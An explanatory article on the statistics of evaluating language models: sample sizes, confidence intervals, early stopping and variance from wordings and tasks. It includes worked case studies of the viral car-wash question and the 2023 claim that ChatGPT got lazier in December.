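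Fisher's test also gives false positives less often than its 5% threshold allows. If both models pass half the time, four runs each produce a significant result, 4 to 0 in either direction, in only 0.8% of comparisons. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call the test overly conservative for small samples and recommend Bayesian calculations instead. With a uniform prior on each success rate, a 3 to 0 result gives a 98.6% chance that A is better. That prior treats large differences as quite likely and rules out exact equality. A reader who starts by giving equality a 50% chance should still give it about 10% after seeing 3 to 0. So three runs each can be good evidence of a big difference, provided the tester would have reported the result whatever it was.

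### How many runs a given difference needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

n per model = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The part in square brackets, divided by n, is the variance of the measured difference. A difference is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate). To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total, and 2.8² is 7.84. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free software library that does this kind of calculation.

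| Success rates | Runs per model from the formula |
|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 7 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. So a few tries may show that a model is very bad at a task, but they will almost never show which of two good models is better.

The first row gives too few runs. The formula assumes that the measured success rates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for seven runs. By exact calculation, Fisher's test with seven runs each would detect a difference between 90% and 30% only 44% of the time, and it needs 12 runs each to reach 80% power. The correction matters less for larger samples. For 80% against 60%, Fisher's test needs about 90 runs each instead of 79.

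Some researchers recommend far fewer runs because they have an easier goal. Larsen suggests at least three runs per prompt, but only to find a model's most common response to a harmful request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of how often a model fails stabilize after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. After 50 runs, a measured success rate near 50% still has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a reliable model from an erratic one, but not a 70% success rate from a 60% one.

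### When a model never fails

A model that passes every run may still have a failure rate well above zero. If it fails with probability f, it passes all n independent runs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit for the failure rate |
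|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten passes in a row are therefore compatible with a model that fails one time in five. The rule also works in reverse, so ten failures in a row don't show that a model can't do something. By the same rule, showing "five nines" reliability (success in 99.999% of runs) would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) left out some combinations of model and problem type because failures were too rare to estimate with the number of runs the researchers could do.

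The most common formula for a margin of error is unreliable when there are few runs and the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. It gives a range of p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured success rate and n is the number of runs. After ten passes in ten runs, the margin is zero, as if ten runs could prove that the model always passes. After nine passes in ten, the range runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for pass-or-fail data, gives 72% to 100% for ten passes and 60% to 98% for nine.

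Bowyer and colleagues tested several such methods on simulated results with known success rates. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Even with 100 questions, the common formula's intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every sample size from 3 to 100. The researchers accept the common formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but see no reason to prefer it, since the alternatives are just as easy to use.

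### Stopping early

A tester who plans 79 runs may find the answer obvious after 20, but stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks significant produces too many false positives. If two models are equally good and the tester checks at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues avoid this in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) with a method from clinical trials. The tester decides in advance how many times to check and uses the same stricter threshold for every check, about 1.6% if there are five.

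The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets a tester decide after every run whether to stop. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The tester picks two success rates to tell apart, updates the likelihood ratio after each run, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, they are 19 and 1/19.

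Suppose a company claims that its model passes a prompt 90% of the time, and a critic says 60%. A failure is 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as probable at the critic's rate as at the company's, and a pass is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 times as probable. The tester multiplies these ratios together as the runs come in. Three failures in a row give 64, so the tester can stop and accept the critic's rate. Eight passes in a row give 0.039, which is below the cutoff of 1/19, so the tester accepts the company's rate. Mixed results take longer. If one of the two rates is correct, the test needs roughly 10 to 13 runs on average, compared with about 20 for a fixed-length test with similar error rates. No other test with the same error rates has a lower average.

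Testers who need only a rough benchmark score can skip even more runs by stopping early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough, for example to within 2.5 points either way. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the final score by at most 2.2 points. It stops less readily when the measured success rate is below 1%, because stopping too soon could miss a rare but dangerous success.

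Stopping early saves far fewer questions when the models have similar scores. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that comparing such models may take almost the full set.

### Adding wordings

All these calculations apply to one exact prompt. If the claim covers every reasonable wording of a request, the tester also has to sample wordings. With V wordings and R runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

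(wording variance)/V + (sampling variance)/(V × R)

More runs of the same wordings reduce only the second term, whereas new wordings reduce both.

Suppose a model's average success rate is 0.6, and its success rates on different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Wording contributes 0.15² = 0.0225, which leaves 0.2175 for random sampling. A tester could divide 100 runs among wordings in several ways.

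| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.157 |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | 0.067 |
| 50 wordings, 2 runs each | 0.051 |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | 0.049 |

With a single wording, even a million runs would leave a standard error of 0.15. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for all four designs, which is about a third of the correct value for the first.

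For a given number of runs, using each wording once gives the most precise average but, as in *Brittlebench*, can't separate the effect of wording from chance. Running 50 wordings twice each lets you measure both, and the average is almost as precise.

The formula assumes a random sample of the wordings people might use. Ten versions by one writer may be too alike to meet this condition, so it's better to ask several people to write the request in their own words, without showing them an example.

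### Comparing two models on the same wordings

When both models get the same wordings, a wording that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them. The comparison depends on how much the gap between the models changes from one wording to another, which statisticians call the model-by-wording interaction. Here are two possible rivals for model A.

| | First wording | Second wording |
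|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 45% |
| Model B | 65% | 35% |
| Model C | 45% | 65% |

A and B both score 30 points lower on the second wording, but A leads B by 10 points on each, so either wording alone would give the right answer. A leads C by 30 points on the first wording and trails by 20 on the second. Its average lead over C is therefore 5 points, which you couldn't calculate from either wording alone.

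The variance of the measured difference is

(variance of the gap across wordings)/V + (sampling variance of A + sampling variance of B)/(V × R)

If each model's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.15 across wordings, the standard deviation of the gap between the two rates depends on how much the same wordings are hard for both models. It is 0.21 if the rates are uncorrelated, 0.15 if their correlation is 0.5 and 0.07 if it is 0.9. A tester should calculate the gap for each wording and treat those gaps as the data, because a single Fisher's test on all the runs would treat ten runs of one wording as ten different wordings.

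*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar interaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The 17 models on its leaderboard had run with up to six scaffolds, and some models suited particular scaffolds better than others, an interaction with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published margins of error reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and by those margins 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models differ clearly. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the two models' ranges overlapped in all 16 pairs.

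### Adding different tasks

A claim about a whole kind of task, such as "A is better at riddles", needs a sample of tasks as well. Psychologists faced a similar problem in experiments on memory and reading. They would test many people on a small set of words and check whether the result was likely to hold for other people, but they often didn't check whether it would hold for other words. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because the statistics treated the chosen words as fixed, as if no others existed. He recommended treating both the people and the words as samples. Someone who runs one riddle a hundred times and then makes a claim about riddles in general makes the same mistake, because the repeated runs don't show whether the result holds for other riddles.

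Tasks add a third term to the variance. With T tasks, V wordings of each and R runs of each wording, it is

(task variance)/T + (wording variance)/(T × V) + (sampling variance)/(T × V × R)

where the wording variance is now the average variance between wordings of the same task.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) includes an example with one wording per question, in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total variance, asking four times removes half, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes as many runs as asking each one twice, but removes half the variance. With 100 runs in total, the standard error is 5 points for 100 questions asked once, 10 points for ten questions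 asked ten times, and 29 points for one question asked 100 times.

**Related tasks count for less.** Ten riddles that use the same trick with different names give less evidence than ten unrelated riddles. If a test has m tasks from each source, the variance of the average is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of unrelated tasks, where ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of about 0.74 for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that fills in templates with new names and numbers. With that correlation, using ten problems from one template multiplies the variance by about 7.7, so they give about as much evidence as 1.3 unrelated problems.

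Qiu also drew sets of 100 problems repeatedly to see how much the model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The increase was larger than expected from the factor of 7.7, partly because 100 templates were a large share of the 250 available, so the scores on sets with 100 different templates varied unusually little.

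Tasks from the same source are not always so alike. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, ρ was only about 0.04 for tasks from the same project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

**Counting the questions that separate the models.** If a tester asks both models a list of unrelated questions once each, an exact test can be done by hand. Questions that both models pass or both fail don't favour either one, so only the others count. If the models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning each of these. Five wins to none has a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, and six to none has 3.1%. The smallest significant results at the 5% level are 6 to 0, 8 to 1 and 10 to 2. A list of 20 questions may not contain even six on which two good models differ.

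Comparing more than two models calls for a stricter threshold, because each extra pair is another opportunity for a difference to look significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. A test using the results for individual questions might have separated some of these pairs, but those results were not public.

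### When repeating the same question pays

Wang and Messing seem to disagree about the value of repeating each question. Wang finds that averaging several answers to each question makes comparisons much more sensitive, while Messing finds that repeats often add little compared with more questions, wordings or judges.

Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The following differences would be statistically significant for two models that each solve about half of them.

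| Method | Significant difference |
|---|---|
| Compare total scores from one run | 11 points |
| Compare the models problem by problem | 8 points |
| Compare problem by problem and average many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Comparing models problem by problem helps because the same problems tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Most of the remaining noise comes from random sampling, which can be reduced by averaging repeated runs. In one training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from random sampling was about six times that from the choice of problems. Wang estimates that averaging 36 answers per problem would let researchers detect differences about a quarter as large.

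Messing studied the error in an average score, where differences in difficulty between questions don't cancel. In a test with 200 MMLU questions, variation between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of that average, and the three terms involving the wording accounted for 2.7%. Messing also found that, for the same number of runs, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using new questions first and new wordings once the questions ran out.

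Both results are correct for their designs. When new questions are available, running a new one improves precision more than repeating an old one, because it reduces both the question variance and the sampling variance. When the list is fixed, as with HumanEval's 164 problems, repeats are the main way to make a comparison of two similar models more precise. Random sampling can cause large errors on a fixed list. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score on 500 problems varied by up to 6 points between runs.

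Miller's formula for planning a comparison covers both cases:

n = 7.84 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions, δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the gap between the models across questions, σ² is each model's sampling variance and K is the number of answers per question. Repeats help until the σ²/K terms are small compared with ω². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller uses ω² = 1/9, but the stated correlation of 0.5 between the models gives 1/12. The correct figures are about 12.8 and 6.8 points, so repeats help slightly more than Miller reports.

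**Scoring by another model.** Messing's warning about judges comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which three models judged whether answers were safe. The choice of judge, including its interactions with questions and wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut the error by only 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

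Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about judges when comparing two small models before and after extra training. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so more questions would help more than a better judge. The studies measured different things. A judge that is too strict changes an absolute safety score, but its error cancels in a before-and-after comparison if it is equally strict both times. An informal tester can get much the same protection by scoring both models' answers by the same rules, without knowing which model wrote which.

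With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines a true-or-false test on which one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 61%. Enough runs would show that the second is better, but a user who asked each question many times and took the most common answer would get every question right with either model. So a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

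Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers. In Miller's example, a model's success rates on the questions in a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions with rates above 50% and always fails the rest. This removes the randomness of sampling but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variance. If the success rates were spread evenly between 33% and 100% instead, temperature zero would also raise the average score from 67% to 75%.

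### What each budget can detect

The table below gives the smallest difference between two models, in percentage points, that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. The three columns for a single task assume, as in the wording example, average success rates near 60%, a standard deviation of 15 points across wordings and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. In the last column, each run is a new, unrelated task given to both models, with Miller's evenly spread success rates and the same correlation.

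| Runs per model | One prompt, claim about that prompt | One prompt, claim about all wordings | Ten wordings, claim about all wordings | A new task each run, claim about that kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 59 | 43 | 40 |
| 100 | 19 | 46 | 23 | 18 |
| 400 | 10 | 43 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 42 | 15 | 6 |

These figures use the bell-curve approximation, so the first row is somewhat optimistic. The column for ten wordings is too, because ten gaps give only a rough estimate of how much the gap varies. A tester who uses only one prompt can't estimate that variation and would have to take it from earlier tests.

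Someone with an evening to compare two chatbots will learn more from trying 20 unrelated tasks once each than from asking one favourite riddle 20 times, unless they only care about that riddle. The 20-task test can distinguish a model that passes 80% of the time from one that passes 40%. Distinguishing 70% from 60% would take more than 300 tasks.

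## The car wash question, asked once and asked ten times

In February 2026, people began telling chatbots "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and asking "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and people shared screenshots of many other chatbots' answers.

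Opper, a company that sells access to other companies' models, then ran a more careful test, described in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). The company asked 53 models the question once each, then ten more times each, with no system prompt and no memory of earlier runs. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason.

### One run against ten

Eleven models passed the single run and 42 failed it. The table sorts both groups by how they did in the ten repeats.

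| Passes in ten runs | Models that passed the single run | Models that failed the single run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 (GLM-4.7) |
| 5 | 1 (Kimi K2.5) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 (Sonar Pro) | 2 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 (Sonar) | 32 |

The five with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older, lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

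The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% in the single runs (11 of 53) to 20% in the repeats (106 of 530). Wunderlich nevertheless writes that the results got worse, since only five of the 11 models that had passed could do so every time. Those 11 models fell from 100% to 75%, while the 42 that had failed rose from 0% to 6%. Some movement in both directions is expected whenever a tester sorts models by one run and then repeats the test, because some of the passes were lucky and some of the failures unlucky. One unlucky failure was GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which then passed six of its ten repeats.

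Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, was the most extreme case, passing once and then failing ten times. If its success rate was the same throughout, the probability of that sequence is at most 3.5%, though one such case among 53 models isn't very surprising. Sonar's passing answer relied on an odd argument: walking burns calories, producing the food to replace them causes pollution, and driving 50 meters is therefore cleaner. In the repeats it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

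### How many of the contrasts held up

Anyone could have paired one of the 11 passes with one of the 42 failures and posted "A passed, B failed". There are 462 such pairs (11 × 42), and the ten repeats show how many were misleading.

In 416 pairs (90%), A also scored higher than B in the repeats. The two models tied in 34 pairs, and B scored higher in 12. A's lead over ten runs was statistically significant by Fisher's test in 351 pairs. The other 111 (24%) include the ties and reversals.

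So a reader who picked one of these contrasts at random and believed it would usually have been right about which model was better at this question. Single runs usually ranked the models correctly because 38 of the 53 scored either 0 or 10. One run of each is usually enough to tell a model that nearly always passes from one that nearly always fails.

The 10% is a rough figure, however, because people don't share pairs at random and the 462 pairs come from only 53 single runs. Sonar's one lucky pass accounts for 42 of the 46 ties and reversals, and Sonar and Sonar Pro together account for 84 of the 111 pairs without a significant lead. Far fewer contrasts would have been misleading if both had failed the single run, and many more would have been if two or three other weak models had been lucky.

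The repeats also show what would happen if someone reran both models in one of these pairs once. On average, A would pass and B would fail again 70% of the time. Both would fail 24% of the time, both would pass 4% of the time, and A would fail while B passed between 1% and 2% of the time. Someone trying to reproduce a friend's screenshot would therefore fail three times in ten, even though the friend was usually right about which model was better.

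A model picked at random from the list had a 20% chance of passing before any test. That chance rose to 75% after one pass and fell to 6% after one failure. The ten repeats alone give nearly the same figures, 73% and 7%, which is what a Beta(0.1, 0.4) prior would predict. One run was informative here, much as it was for Claude Opus 5.5 on the satellite questions.

A product gives a first answer to every customer, so a test should measure how often those answers are right. Opper estimated this success rate by repeating the question in fresh chats. *The Carwash Test*, a personal website that tried a similar question on many chatbots between March and May 2026, defends asking only once, arguing that a test should use a model's first answer because most products do.

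### What ten runs can't separate

Opper's list includes Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, the second time with the label "EU", which presumably means a copy on European servers. One entry passed 4 of its 10 runs and the other passed 2. If this was the same model with the same settings, chance alone could explain the gap, because two sets of ten runs with a true success rate of 30% differ by two or more passes 46% of the time.

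The data also can't rank the best eight models, because GPT-5's 7 out of 10 is not significantly worse than a perfect score (p = 0.21). They do show that those eight did better than the 33 models that scored zero, including GPT-5's successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

That last result may reflect settings more than ability, since Opper used each company's defaults. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have their reasoning switched off. Opper's data only partly support this. Grok-4-1 scored 8 with reasoning and 0 without, but Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 0 and the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored 10.

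Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and all ten runs used the same prompt. The results therefore can't establish Wunderlich's conclusion that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models with no passes.

### The human score

Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people with the same two choices, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich says that GPT-5, which answered correctly 7 times out of 10, was about as reliable as the average person.

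The margin of error for the human figure is less than one percentage point, but GPT-5's ten runs are compatible with any success rate from about 40% to 89%. The two numbers also describe different kinds of variation. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who chose "drive" and doesn't show whether any of them would give the same answer again. Perhaps seven in ten would say "drive" every time, whereas GPT-5 gave both answers to the same prompt.

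According to IBM, some defenders of the models called the question unclear. People rarely ask something with such an obvious answer, so a listener might suppose the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have made this assumption when it told the user to walk there and then drive the car through. But most of the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "walk" even though it noted that the user might need to drive the car into the wash.

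### The same model with a different prompt

Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that failed all ten runs. Jo asked it a version of the question with a distance of 100 meters, 20 times under each of six conditions.

| What Jo added to the question | Passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser role and facts about the user, whose car was in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
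| Adviser role and the STAR method | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser role, STAR method and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and background on the situation | 20 of 20 |

STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a method for answering job interview questions, made the model write down the task before recommending anything. With the adviser role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 runs that passed, and as getting the person there in the three that failed. This is another example of wording early in the text determining the rest of the answer.

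The jump from 6 passes to 17 is too large to be luck (p = 0.001), but the steps from 17 to 19 and 20 could be luck. Jo says the extra facts were necessary for perfect reliability, yet even the difference between 17 and 20 has a p-value of 0.23.

The range from 0% to 100% shows that Sonnet 4.5 could reach the right answer, but it doesn't measure prompt sensitivity, because these prompts are not paraphrases. When Jo responded to the failures under the plain prompt by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time, although that question nearly gives the answer away.

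Jo's scoring also went wrong at first. The first program looked for the words "walk" and "drive", but most answers discussed both, so it classified them as ambiguous and reported a success rate of 0% under every condition. Jo replaced it with one that looked for phrases such as "should drive".

The study started with an anecdote about InterviewMate, Jo's app for coaching people in job interviews, which answered "drive" when other chatbots said "walk". Jo wanted to know which part of the app's long system prompt was responsible. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) admits that this first answer was not reproducible.

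The follow-up used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt from the first study, the model passed 20 of 20 runs, then 100 of 100. With the same instructions inside InterviewMate's own prompt of more than 60 lines, it passed 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. After 120 passes in a row, someone who tested only the short prompt would have been confident in a model that failed most of the time in the actual app.

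Jo's explanation is that other instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model state a conclusion before it had reasoned. In one manual test, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and told the user to drive. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing or moving the instruction. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so STAR may have contributed little to the model's perfect score.

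### The same problem with a different errand

A hundred wordings of the car wash question would still show only how a model handles that one problem. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether success carries over to other problems with an unstated requirement.

They first tested seven open models on three questions, about a car wash, a petrol station and a tire shop, each worded six ways. To remove the randomness of sampling, they compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word instead of having the models write an answer. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the car wash question, and GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability in all six. Paraphrasing this question therefore never changed which word was more likely, but changing the errand sometimes did. For Qwen3-8B, "drive" was never the more likely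 word in the car wash question, but it was in two of the six wordings about petrol and four of the six about a flat tire.

GPT-OSS-120B had passed only one of Opper's ten runs. The distances differed (100 meters against 50), and Opper's models had to give a reason, so either change could explain the different result. To see why the model preferred "drive", the researchers varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and asked a matching question about going out for coffee. GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away, so a small effect from the words about washing a car was enough to produce the right answer. The other models preferred walking so strongly at short distances that a similar effect didn't change their choice.

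Li and colleagues also wrote 142 everyday problems with hidden requirements and ran each ten times on 14 models. In one of the five groups of problems, as in the car wash question, some object had to be at the destination. These are the results on that group for five models that Opper had also tested.

| Model | Opper's car wash question | Similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 81% |
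| Kimi K2.5 | 5 of 10 | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 of 10 | 32% |

The models' ranking partly matches Opper's, but the gaps between them are very different. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 solved most problems of this kind, although they had failed Opper's question every time. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, but with so few problems in the group, that could easily be luck. Opper's ten repeats were enough to show that Opus was much better than GPT-5.2 at one wording of one question, but its lead on similar problems was much smaller.

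### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also pass the car wash question every time by always recommending driving, without taking into account that the car has to be there. Li and colleagues therefore suggest asking a second question without that requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes the purpose of the trip into account should switch to "walk".

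They built 100 such pairs, in which changing a word or two reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp. People rated every pair, and ten models answered each question seven times. Each model's score was the rate at which it chose the more cautious action when that was necessary, minus the rate at which it did so when that was unnecessary. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

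Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action 100% of the time when it was necessary, the best result of the ten models. But it also chose it 18% of the time when it wasn't necessary, which gave it a score of 0.82 and fourth place. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first with 0.88, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, though this somewhat overstates their performance because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

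The same check casts doubt on some apparent remedies. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that buried an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among prices, distances and times. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, 8.8%. An instruction to check first whether the task was feasible raised the scores of both models tested with it.

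But every request in that test contained a trap, so an instruction that just made a model more suspicious would also have raised its score. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models and scored them on pairs. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was small. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the key resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious action when it was unnecessary 31 percentage points more often. Jo's STAR method has not been checked this way, since Jo never tried it on an errand where walking was the right answer.

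The low scores in the study by Wu and colleagues don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, as the researchers acknowledge. They rewrote the requests until strong models failed, then kept the most effective versions. They used four of the 12 tested models, including Opus 4.7, for this selection. Viral screenshots result from the same kind of selection, but the researchers disclosed theirs and repeated each selected request five times to exclude flukes.

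Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. When they asked about the impossible premise without the surrounding task, four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. However, they asked only about cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about the many cases in which a model never mentioned the problem.

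### After the question became famous

Li and colleagues date the Mastodon post to February 15 and Opper's results to February 19, so Opper's models could hardly have learned the answer in training, though later models may have. IBM quotes its researcher Marina Danilevsky as saying the question no longer works because it has been on Reddit and has "been learned". Danilevsky cites no test, but the concern is reasonable because companies train models on large amounts of web text.

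A pass is weaker evidence of understanding if the model may have seen the answer in training. Suppose a model that understands such problems passes the car wash question 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 20% of the time. A single pass is then 4.75 times as likely to come from the first model as from the second, if both were equally likely beforehand. If training on the famous question raises the second model's success rate to 90%, that ratio falls to 1.06. Repeating the question doesn't solve this, since a model can give a memorised answer every time.

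A less familiar errand is a better test. In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. On average, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time. The gift card question tests the opposite case, where walking is the better answer, because a model that has only memorised "drive to the car wash" will probably recommend driving there for a gift card too.

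## Viral claims about models that were tested again

Some viral claims about language models rest on much more data than a screenshot. The claims below were based on tests ranging from six tasks to nearly a thousand runs, and other people later repeated or checked those tests. Extra runs often made little difference, because the problem was the choice of questions or the version of the product tested.

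### The December slowdown

In late November 2023, ChatGPT users began complaining that the chatbot had become lazy. Science Times (2023) describes one user whom the chatbot told to fill in the remaining data. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11, so people looked for other causes. One popular guess was that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

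Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this guess on GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. Lynch sent it the same programming task 954 times, half with a system prompt that gave the month as May and half with one that said December. Willison quotes the results, in which answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5% (p ≈ 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

The AI researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce this claim. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports that the first retest used 80 runs per month and had a p-value of about 0.089. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a retest of this size had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the effect if it was real.

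If the true difference was 212 characters, the retest, with 80 runs per month, had about a 56% chance of finding a significant difference. This estimate comes from Lynch's p-value, which corresponds to a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, so one standard error was 212/5.2, or about 41 characters. The standard error of a difference between two averages is s × √(2/n), where s is the standard deviation of a single answer's length and n is the number of runs per month. Lynch had 477 runs per month, so s was about 630 characters. With 80 runs, the standard error rises to about 100 characters, and a difference of 212 characters is about 2.1 standard errors, slightly above the 1.96 needed for significance. An 80% chance would have taken about 140 runs per month.

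The first retest may even have supported Lynch. Its p-value of 0.089 means that the measured difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, but Ximalaya's summary doesn't give the direction. If the December answers were shorter, the result is nearly four times as probable if Lynch's effect is real as if the month makes no difference. If they were longer, the result is strong evidence against Lynch.

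Arawjo's next attempt is better evidence against the claim. In a post that Science Times reproduces, Arawjo reported still finding no effect "at N=240". The power was about 96% if that means 240 runs per month, or about 74% if it means 240 in total.

Arawjo also objected that Lynch's t-test was invalid because the lengths of the answers don't follow a bell curve. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo found no difference when he used a test suited to such data. But the objection to the t-test is weak, because the test compares averages, and the average of 477 answers closely follows a bell curve even if single answers don't, unless a few of them are extremely long.

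Chance is also unlikely to explain Lynch's original result, since a p-value that small would occur about once in four million tests if the month had no effect. It is more likely that the two testers' setups differed, or that Lynch's two groups of runs differed in some way besides the month. For example, if a tester sends all the May requests first, any change on the company's servers before the December requests will look like an effect of the month. Sending the requests in random order prevents this.

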